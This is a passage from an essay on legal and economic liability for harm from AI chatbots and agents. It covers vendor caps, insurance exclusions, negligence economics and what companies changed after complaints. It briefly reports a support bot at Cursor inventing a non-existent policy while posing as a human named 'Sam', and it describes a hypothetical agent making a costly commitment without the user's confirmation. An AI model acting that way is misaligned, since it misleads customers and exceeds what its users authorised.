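Suppose a heating company pays a vendor $20,000 a month for the model behind its support bot. The bot gives a bakery dangerous instructions for relighting its boiler, which lead to a fire that destroys the building. A court orders the heating company to pay $5 million. The company's contract with the vendor caps the vendor's liability at twelve months' fees, or $240,000, so the company must cover at least $4.76 million before insurance.

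The heating company may recover nothing from the vendor. If the contract supplies outputs "as is", a wrong answer may not be a breach. Anthropic and OpenAI also exclude indirect losses, and a vendor could argue that the payment to the bakery is an indirect loss. The following figures assume that the heating company overcomes these objections and that an arbitrator divides the fault between it and the vendor.

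| Vendor's share of fault | Cap | Vendor pays | Deployer bears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | None | $3 million | $2 million |
| 60% | $2 million | $2 million | $3 million |
| 60% | $240,000 | $240,000 | $4.76 million |
| 10% | $240,000 | $240,000 | $4.76 million |
| 3% | $240,000 | $150,000 | $4.85 million |

The lower cap is 4.8 percent of the loss, so the vendor pays the same amount whether it was 5 percent or 100 percent responsible. The heating company therefore gains nothing by proving that it was careful and the model was almost entirely to blame. Under the $2 million cap, the division of fault affects what the vendor pays only until its share reaches 40 percent.

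Caps matter even more to a vendor when one defect affects many deployers. If a defect caused a $5 million loss at each of 1,000 similar deployers, they would lose $5 billion in total, and the vendor would owe them at most $240 million.

### When the injured person sues the vendor

The cap does not bind the bakery, which never agreed to it. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) quotes the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz as saying that such allocations "do not bind consumers or regulators". The bakery could therefore sue the vendor for the whole loss, and would have a strong reason to do so if the heating company were insolvent.

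A party suing a vendor over fire damage would need its own legal claim, probably in negligence or product liability because the damage is physical. Someone who lost only money, as Moffatt did, has a much weaker claim against a vendor, because both give limited protection against purely financial loss. Some laws allow a more direct claim, such as the discrimination laws that Mobley used against Workday and the new EU Directive.

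A vendor that loses such a case may be able to recover the money from the deployer. Under the May 2025 agreement, customers must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims related to the applications they build, and the cap does not apply to indemnities. Read literally, the clause would make the heating company reimburse the full $5 million, $240,000 more than it would bear if the bakery had sued it instead. The heating company would argue that the clause does not cover harm caused by OpenAI's own negligence, and many US courts require clear wording before they apply an indemnity to such harm.

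The corresponding clause in Anthropic's terms is narrower. Anthropic could argue that every answer relates to an input, but the clause more naturally covers problems with the material a customer submits, such as confidential data it had no right to use.

### When terms of use bind the user

Consumers who use a chatbot directly also accept terms. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the terms of six services, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, as they stood in November 2025. All six disclaimed any assurance of quality and made users liable for outputs as well as inputs. Treude found that Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to the greater of $100 and the amount the user paid.

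OpenAI's specific terms for AI agents that act and spend money for a user, in the version of 13 November 2026, make users responsible for what the agents do on their behalf, for supervising them in proportion to the possible consequences, and for the transactions they make. Users must report payment errors promptly to their bank or payment provider. That may not help someone whose agent bought the wrong thing, because the bank can answer that the customer gave the software access to the card.

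*Acting with AI* would divide the responsibility differently. In one of its examples, a user asks an AI agent to arrange meetings and a chance to speak at Davos, and the agent agrees to a five-figure sponsorship. A judge would ask whether the interface gave the user a real opportunity to check the commitment before the agent made it. If the software had no spending limit or confirmation step, the developer, tool provider or deployer might be liable. This approach is fairer to users than OpenAI's terms, but a user who has validly agreed to such terms may be unable to recover the loss from the provider.

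Terms bind only people who accepted them after reasonable notice. Clicking "I agree" is usually enough in the US, but Quoine could not rely on a risk statement it had posted without alerting its users. Naibel Benavides Leon was a bystander, so she had no contract with Tesla that could limit her family's claim. Children can generally cancel their contracts. Many US courts refuse to enforce waivers of liability for gross negligence, or for physical injury from a defective consumer product.

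Consumers in the EU are also not bound by a standard term that, contrary to good faith, causes a significant imbalance to their disadvantage. Pandit and colleagues argue that chatbot terms may fail this test because they hold users liable for outputs users cannot control. This argument is persuasive when an answer injures the user, but less so when the user has reason to doubt a false accusation and publishes it anyway.

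### Exclusions in ordinary business insurance

Many business insurance policies do not mention AI, so their wording neither promises nor excludes payment for losses it causes. Insurers call this "silent" cover. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues conclude that most of the risk from AI agents falls under such policies and that insurers have not priced it. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance.

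Whether insurance covers a loss depends partly on the type of policy. Commercial general liability insurance mainly covers physical injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. Errors and omissions insurance covers financial losses that a company's professional mistakes cause others.

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts standard wording for US insurers, published optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. The broadest form, CG 40 47, removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury. CG 40 48 removes only cover for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from separate cover for products and completed work.

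Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 35 08, excludes harm "arising out of" generative AI from coverage. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the definition covers a system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses". The heating company's bot clearly fits this definition. It is less clear whether Workday's ratings and Tesla's Autopilot do, although an insurer might call a rating a response.

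The main uncertainty is how broadly courts will read "arising out of" in AI exclusions. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) gives the example of a contractor who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job without it. If the estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer could refuse to pay. US courts often read "arising out of" broadly, but they also tend to resolve ambiguities in exclusions against the insurer. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (July 2026) reported that there was not yet a leading case on how to interpret the AI exclusions.

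According to Rosanes, the insurance seller Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filings of these exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. One insurer can file in many states, so the count does not show how many businesses have lost cover.

Some insurers have written broader exclusions. Insurance Journal describes one that W. R. Berkley introduced in 2025 for errors and omissions, directors' and officers', and fiduciary insurance. It excludes claims over a policyholder's use or development of AI, and over its failure to notice that material from someone else was AI-generated. A business with this exclusion could be uninsured for a false answer like the one in *Moffatt*. The general liability forms hardly affect such a claim because the loss was purely financial. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also lists exclusion filings by AIG, Great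 American, Cincinnati Financial, Frederick Mutual and Philadelphia, based partly on press reports because the forms are not always public.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Verisk, ISO's parent company, defends exclusions as a way to keep insurers from refusing a customer altogether.

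### Policies written for AI errors

Other insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Leung and colleagues list these among others:

| Policy | Start | Notable feature |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re aiSure | 2018 | Backs a performance guarantee that the policyholder gives its own customers |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Limit raised to $25 million in January 2026 |
| AIUC | July 2025 | $50 million of cover, tied to an audit |
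| Testudo | January 2026 | Aimed at mid-sized companies |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | For small businesses |

Their study relied on insurers' public descriptions, which may suggest broader coverage than the policies provide. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* reports that Armilla's policies cover court claims by customers or others harmed by an underperforming AI product. Such coverage would not extend to every loss from a false answer. In April 2025 a support bot at the coding company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. If customers had left because of it, the lost revenue would not have been a court claim.

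The choice of policy matters more to the heating company than a modest change in the vendor's cap. Suppose the company has $3 million of general liability cover with no deductible. The insurer pays $3 million and the vendor $240,000, leaving the company to pay $1.76 million. If the policy includes CG 40 47, the company again pays $4.76 million. A separate AI policy with a $5 million limit could cover the whole judgment. That insurer could then normally pursue the vendor in the company's place, but with only the company's rights, so it too could recover no more than $240,000.

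An AI insurance policy may still exclude the failure that the vendor's cap makes most expensive for the deployer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies supplying the underlying models, because three of them serve more than 80 percent of deployments and one defect could produce claims from many policyholders at once. If the heating company's insurer followed this advice and such a failure caused the fire, the company would bear $4.76 million even though it had bought AI insurance.

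## What the rulings give deployers reason to do

The heating company could have avoided its $5 million bill by preventing the bakery fire. Economists who study accident law mainly ask whether the prospect of paying damages leads companies to take the precautions that are worth their cost.

### When a precaution is worth its cost

The best-known formula for this comes from a case about a sunken barge. On 4 January 1944, a tug's crew threw off a line between barges moored in New York Harbor, and six barges drifted away. One of them, the *Anna C*, hit a tanker, and the tanker's propeller tore a hole in it. The barge's attendant had left 21 hours before it broke loose, so nobody noticed the leak. The barge sank with its cargo of flour, although two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept it afloat.

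In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner had been careless too. He reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of adequate precautions (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) times the size of the loss (L), a test known as the Hand formula. Hand held that the owner should have had someone on board during the working day, so it had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

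Few precautions remove a risk completely, so economists compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2008) describes the aim as minimizing x + p(x)h, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident at that level of care, and h is the harm an accident causes.

Under strict liability, a company pays for its care and for any harm it causes. Its expected cost is x + p(x)h, so it has reason to choose the level of care that is best for society as a whole. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets that level correctly, the company will meet it, because taking less care would make it liable for accidents. In theory, both rules produce the same level of care.

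Strict liability requires evidence of the harm and its cause. Negligence also requires evidence of how much care was reasonable and how much the company took, which the tribunal in *Moffatt* never received.

### A million chats

The theory assumes that victims recover their losses. Suppose a shop's chatbot handles 1,000,000 chats a year and gives a wrong answer in 0.5 percent of them, or 5,000. Customers rely on 10 percent of those answers, and each of these 500 customers loses $200, for a total harm of $100,000 a year.

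A program that checks answers against the shop's published policies would cost $40,000 a year and prevent 80 percent of the harm. It would save customers $80,000, so a shop that does without it is careless under the Hand formula. But the shop saves money only if enough customers would otherwise make it pay. Under strict liability the figures are:

| Customers who recover their loss | Shop's cost without the safeguard | Shop's cost with the safeguard |
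|---|---|---|
| All | $100,000 | $60,000 |
| Half | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10 percent | $10,000 | $42,000 |
| 3 percent | $3,000 | $40,600 |

The safeguard is worth buying if at least half of the misled customers recover their losses. If only 3 percent do, the shop saves $37,600 by not buying it, and its customers bear nearly all the harm. Under negligence the threshold is 40 percent, because a shop with the safeguard has taken reasonable care and owes nothing to the 100 customers it still misleads.

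Nobody knows what share of people misled by chatbots recover their money, but it is plausibly low. Many never find out that the answer was wrong, or blame themselves. Moffatt waited 15 months for a decision worth C$812.02. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar victims receive. He also describes a precaution that costs a hundredth of the harm it would prevent. If each victim's loss is smaller than the cost of suing, nobody sues and the company has no financial reason to take even that precaution. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar point about harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

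*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a formal model in which each deployer bears only a fraction of the harm its system causes. Any fraction below 100 percent leads to too little checking. This result is stricter than in the shop example because deployers in the model choose how much to check, while the shop only chooses whether to buy the safeguard. The model also includes a benefit to other companies, which can use the tools and safety knowledge from one deployer's checking for free.

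A large deployer can have reason to buy a safeguard even when customers recover only a small share of their losses. If the chatbot handled 100 million chats and the safeguard still cost $40,000, it would prevent $8 million of harm. At a 3 percent recovery rate, it would save the shop $240,000 in damages, six times its price. Liability for small losses therefore gives large deployers much more reason than small ones to buy software safeguards, unless the price rises with use.

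### What raises the cost of a wrong answer

A single negligence finding gives the shop little more reason to change, because it costs $200 and perhaps some legal fees. Its later effects may matter more, since other customers learn that they have a claim and the shop can no longer call the error unforeseeable. But if publicity raised the share of customers who win damages from 3 to 10 percent, the shop would pay $10,000 in damages and still have no financial reason to spend $40,000.

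Shavell's remedy is to increase damages when injurers often escape liability. If a victim recovers with probability q, damages should be the loss divided by q. At 3 percent, each successful customer would receive about $6,667 instead of $200, and 15 of them would cost the shop the full $100,000. Punitive damages and fixed sums, such as the $5,000 for each violation of California's wiretap law, can have a similar effect. But larger awards attract more claims. If 100 customers sued and won $6,667 each, the shop would pay about $667,000 for $100,000 of harm, and might shut down a useful chatbot.

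A class action increases the number of people who recover money. If a settlement paid all 500 customers 60 percent of their losses, it would cost the shop $60,000, more than the safeguard would have cost. But few lawyers would bring a class action over $100,000. The shop's terms may also require customers to arbitrate individually, and the shop could argue that each customer must separately prove they relied on the chatbot. Class actions are a more realistic threat to a deployer with 100 million chats.

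A fine for each repetition doesn't depend on customers, because the consumer association can test the chatbot itself. The Hamm order allows up to €250,000 for each culpable breach. If the shop faced a $250,000 fine for repeating a false statement, the $40,000 safeguard would pay for itself if it removed a 16 percent chance of one such fine. But judges usually set first fines far below the maximum, and the order covers only particular statements, so the shop's cheapest response is a word filter like Aesthetify's. Such an order gives a company a strong reason to fix the error somebody has complained about, but much less reason to look for others.

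### Whether to use a chatbot at all

Shavell (1980) pointed out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that liability also affects how much of a risky activity people do. Suppose the chatbot saves the shop $50,000 a year compared with human staff, and assume for now that the staff make no mistakes. After paying for the safeguard, the shop gains $10,000, but the remaining errors cost customers $20,000. Under negligence, a careful shop keeps the chatbot and its customers bear the loss. Under strict liability with full recovery, the shop would lose $10,000 by using the chatbot, so it would go back to human staff.

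The difference arises because judges in negligence cases consider how carefully a company did something but seldom whether it should have done less of it. English law, as the UK taskforce describes it, has this weakness when careful deployers cause harm. Schneier and Sanders' worry that companies will replace people to escape blame is partly about how much companies use AI.

Liability rules could also lead a shop to use human staff when a chatbot would serve its customers better. If staff misled customers twice as often as the chatbot, but customers could recover damages only for the chatbot's errors, the shop might choose the staff. Strict liability for software needs a comparable rule for people doing the same work, so that the law doesn't favour one over the other.

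Companies also collect only part of the benefit of a useful system, since customers pay nothing extra for a correct answer. A company that paid for every error but earned little from correct answers might withdraw a system that did more good than harm. This is the best version of Google's complaint in Munich that liability would make AI in search impossible. The argument is stronger for a free search summary or a general-purpose chatbot than for a shop's support bot, which already saves the shop money.

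Schneier and Sanders think that the Munich ruling, if it holds, could be devastating for Google's AI Overviews. They cite tests in which the overviews were wrong about 10 percent of the time and, from more than 5 trillion searches a year, calculate that Google produces 16,000 false summaries every second. They count every search as if it produced an overview, and they concede that most errors do no harm. Google could avoid most liability by concentrating on searches that combine a name with a word such as "scam" or "convicted", where a false answer is most likely to damage someone.

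Uncertainty about legal standards can also make companies too cautious, a result Shavell attributes to Craswell and Calfee. A shop that cannot tell how much testing a judge will expect may do more than is worthwhile, or shut down its chatbot, to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

### Whether it pays to keep a distance

Courts in Hamm and Munich held companies responsible partly because the companies could influence what their systems wrote. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Perplexity escaped a hacking claim because, on the evidence so far, the user rather than Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers. A company might conclude from these rulings that it should control its system less.

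Employment law created the same temptation long before AI. A firm is normally liable for its employees' wrongs but not for those of independent contractors. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that this rule discourages firms from directly controlling the people who work for them, even when control is the efficient way to prevent accidents. The rule also encourages firms to hire contractors too poor to pay damages. Kolt's warning that operators might supervise AI agents less applies this argument.

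Three days after the Perplexity ruling, the law firm WSGR advised makers of AI agents to avoid direct connections between their own computers and the websites their tools use. It also told businesses to ask who ultimately controls what the tool does. Ropes & Gray drew the same lesson about system design, but warned that the ruling is not a safe harbour and that more autonomous designs might lead to a different result.

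A company can follow most of this advice without giving up safeguards. Perplexity's servers chose every step the Assistant took, and Perplexity still won the appeal. A maker can let the user's browser connect to the website and have its own servers refuse a suspicious purchase or ask the user to confirm the price. The risk is that the judges did not decide whether more control could amount to entering the website. The digital rights group EFF reads the ruling as a finding that Perplexity had too little control. If lawyers generally adopt that reading, a cautious maker may hesitate to add a check that makes its control more visible. EFF welcomes the decision because large companies use hacking claims to threaten small developers of useful tools.

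The German rulings give companies little reason to distance themselves from their chatbots. The Hamm judges counted Aesthetify's quick repair against it, as evidence of its influence over the chatbot, but this was not their only reason, so Aesthetify would probably have lost without a filter too. Once an order is in force, a company that cannot control its chatbot is worse off than one that can, because it may be fined the next time the chatbot repeats the prohibited statement.

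In negligence, failing to supervise can itself be careless. The owner of the barge *Anna C* had to bear part of its loss because it had left nobody on board. A judge could apply the same reasoning to a company that lets an AI agent spend customers' money with no limit, no confirmation step and nobody watching for errors. This is the best answer to the control problem, but it works only where a claimant can sue in negligence and prove what the company could have done to prevent the loss. There is no equivalent argument in a hacking case that depends on who made the connection.

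#### Records and tests

A company may also want to avoid knowing about a risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) proposes that courts treat an AI system's logs and risk assessments as evidence of what its developer should have done, much as they treat a company's internal documents. A developer whose system rated a harm as likely would then struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This would help claimants, but a company could respond by recording less.

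Judges can counter the advantage a company gains from deleting chat logs by holding missing records against it, as Rivers did with Air Canada's missing fare evidence and as English courts may do. *Acting with AI* accepts that strict liability serves victims better where evidence of the interaction is genuinely unavailable. If judges applied strict liability whenever a company had chosen not to keep logs, deleting them would no longer help the company.

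Under the ruling that let Workday keep its bias tests secret, a company can test its product through its lawyers, and applicants cannot easily use the results against it in court. That encourages testing, but it also makes suing harder and so weakens the reason to act on what the tests find. *Mobley* also gives vendors a reason to leave more of the screening to employers, since on Judge Lin's reasoning, a vendor that only applies an employer's own criteria is not the employer's agent. That would help applicants only if the employers' rules are fairer than the vendor's ratings.

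### When the company that built the model does not pay

Model developers can distance themselves most easily because their contracts leave most losses with deployers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) makes the economic objection that liability should fall on whoever can reduce the expected harm at the lowest cost. If several companies can each reduce it, exempting one encourages that company to invest too little in doing so. In the book's example, a human supervisor is held responsible for approving an action when the error came from the system that retrieved the information.

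A developer might still invest in safety because its customers want a safer model. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a developer that supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Only the firms are liable for accidents. They can train the model further on their own data or pay the developer for extra safety training, so their liability can give the developer some financial reason to invest in safety.

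That mechanism depends on how much deployers expect to pay in damages. In the chatbot example, a shop whose customers recover 3 percent of their losses saves $2,400 in damages by preventing 80 percent of the harm. It would therefore pay its vendor no more than $2,400 for an improvement worth $80,000 to its customers.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general developer that builds a technology and a specialist that adapts it, with the two sharing the revenue. In this model, a weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe, because the developer moves first and can leave safety work to a specialist that must meet the standard anyway. The model concerns regulation, not damages, but courts that make only deployers pay, and pay little, create some of the same conditions.

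One answer is to make developers liable too. Colorado's 2026 law does this for discrimination claims over important automated decisions, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026). The law divides fault between developers and deployers by their relative responsibility.

The best evidence against extending liability too far comes from medicine. Galasso and Luo's *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022) studied a surge in liability risk for US companies that supplied polymers for medical implants. Innovation in implants fell sharply, although liability had risen for the suppliers and not for the implant makers in particular. Model developers resemble those suppliers because many products depend on them. But the polymers were a small business for large chemical companies, which could easily stop selling them, whereas selling access to models is a main business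 for companies such as Anthropic.

Damages may also be a minor concern for a company trying to keep up with competitors. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) suggests that many AI companies see falling behind as a greater threat to their survival than liability, because very large liabilities are rare and uncertain. A company has even less reason to fear damages beyond what it could pay. Shavell calls this the judgment-proof problem and lists minimum asset requirements and safety regulation among the responses.

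### What companies changed after complaints

One of the clearest examples of a company changing its practice involved no known legal claim. In April 2025, users of Cursor, a coding assistant made by the start-up Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Sharon Goldman (2025) reported in *A customer support AI went rogue* that a support email signed "Sam" told them this was expected under a new policy. Sam was an AI system, and the policy did not exist. Users discussed the answer on Hacker News and Reddit, and some cancelled their subscriptions.

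Cursor's co-founder Michael Truell apologised publicly. According to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, the company began labelling AI-written support emails, refunded the developer who had raised the problem and fixed the fault that caused the logouts. A label makes customers less likely to mistake the software for a person, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. Cursor kept using AI for support after the incident. In December 2025, Fortune's *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* reported that the company had automated about 80 percent of its own employees' support tickets.

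Shavell's account of product liability helps explain Cursor's quick response. If customers know a product's risks, they pay less for a risky one, so the seller has reason to improve it even without lawsuits. Cursor's customers were software developers who discussed the error in public and could easily leave. An applicant rejected by Workday's software, or a publisher that Google's AI accuses of fraud, can't put the same pressure on the company by cancelling a subscription.

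The parcel company DPD reacted in much the same way in January 2024, when a customer posted a conversation in which its chatbot swore and criticised the company. DPD switched off the AI part of the chatbot, again without a lawsuit. These two incidents are useful for judging what companies did after legal claims:

| Company | Claim or complaint | Change |
|---|---|---|
| DPD | Customer's online post, January 2024 | Switched off the AI |
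| Air Canada | Tribunal ruling, February 2024 | Chatbot no longer on its website that month |
| SafeRent | Class action, settlement approved November 2024 | Stopped scoring applicants with housing vouchers unless experts had validated the score |
| Aesthetify | Warning letter, April 2025 | Switched off the chatbot, then added a prompt rule and a word filter |
| Cursor | Online complaints, April 2025 | Labelled AI replies and refunded a developer |
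| OpenAI | Raine family's lawsuit, August 2025 | Parental controls in September 2025, ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026 |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024, and later suits | Announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended chats for under-18s |

SafeRent is the only clear case in which a legal claim caused the change, because the settlement required it. The evidence is next strongest for Aesthetify, which switched off its chatbot as soon as it received a letter demanding money and a promise, although an angry customer's email might have had the same effect.

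It is much harder to tell what caused the other changes. Air Canada's representative had noted the problem for correction a year before the ruling, and the airline could have removed the chatbot for commercial reasons. OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the Raines sued, but the case had also attracted heavy press coverage, and the company may have started work on the controls before the suit. Character.AI announced its age limit a year after Garcia sued, citing news reports and regulators' questions. By then the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, and California had passed a law on them.

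*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) is more sceptical, arguing that companies respond to legal cases with minimal or even counterproductive changes. It cites Meta, which later expanded its chatbots' capabilities to include explicit romantic role-play. Examples on either side are weak evidence, because the press reports product changes that follow a lawsuit but usually misses companies that change nothing. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because a shop that reads about *Moffatt* and therefore tests its chatbot before launch produces no incident to report.

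The closest experimental work, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, examines how mock jurors divide fault for harm involving generative AI, and whether they adjust the percentages near a "liability cliff", a threshold where a small change in the division of fault decides whether the victim is paid at all. In one scenario, about lost data, victims recover nothing once their share of the fault reaches a set limit. Best and Donohue earlier found that real juries were less likely to put a victim's share above 50 percent where doing so would leave the victim with nothing. If jurors do the same in AI cases, deployers can rely less on a customer's carelessness than the formal rules suggest. The experiment does not test whether deployers who expect such verdicts take more care.

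No published study appears to have tested directly whether changes in liability law affect chatbots' error rates or safeguards. A useful study would compare similar chatbots before and after a change in the law, in places that changed it and places that did not. The EU's new Product Liability Directive would suit such a study better than California's ban on the autonomy defence, which created no new claim. Researchers could compare companion apps sold in the EU with those sold in Britain or Switzerland, though any effect would be harder to detect where companies sell the same app everywhere.
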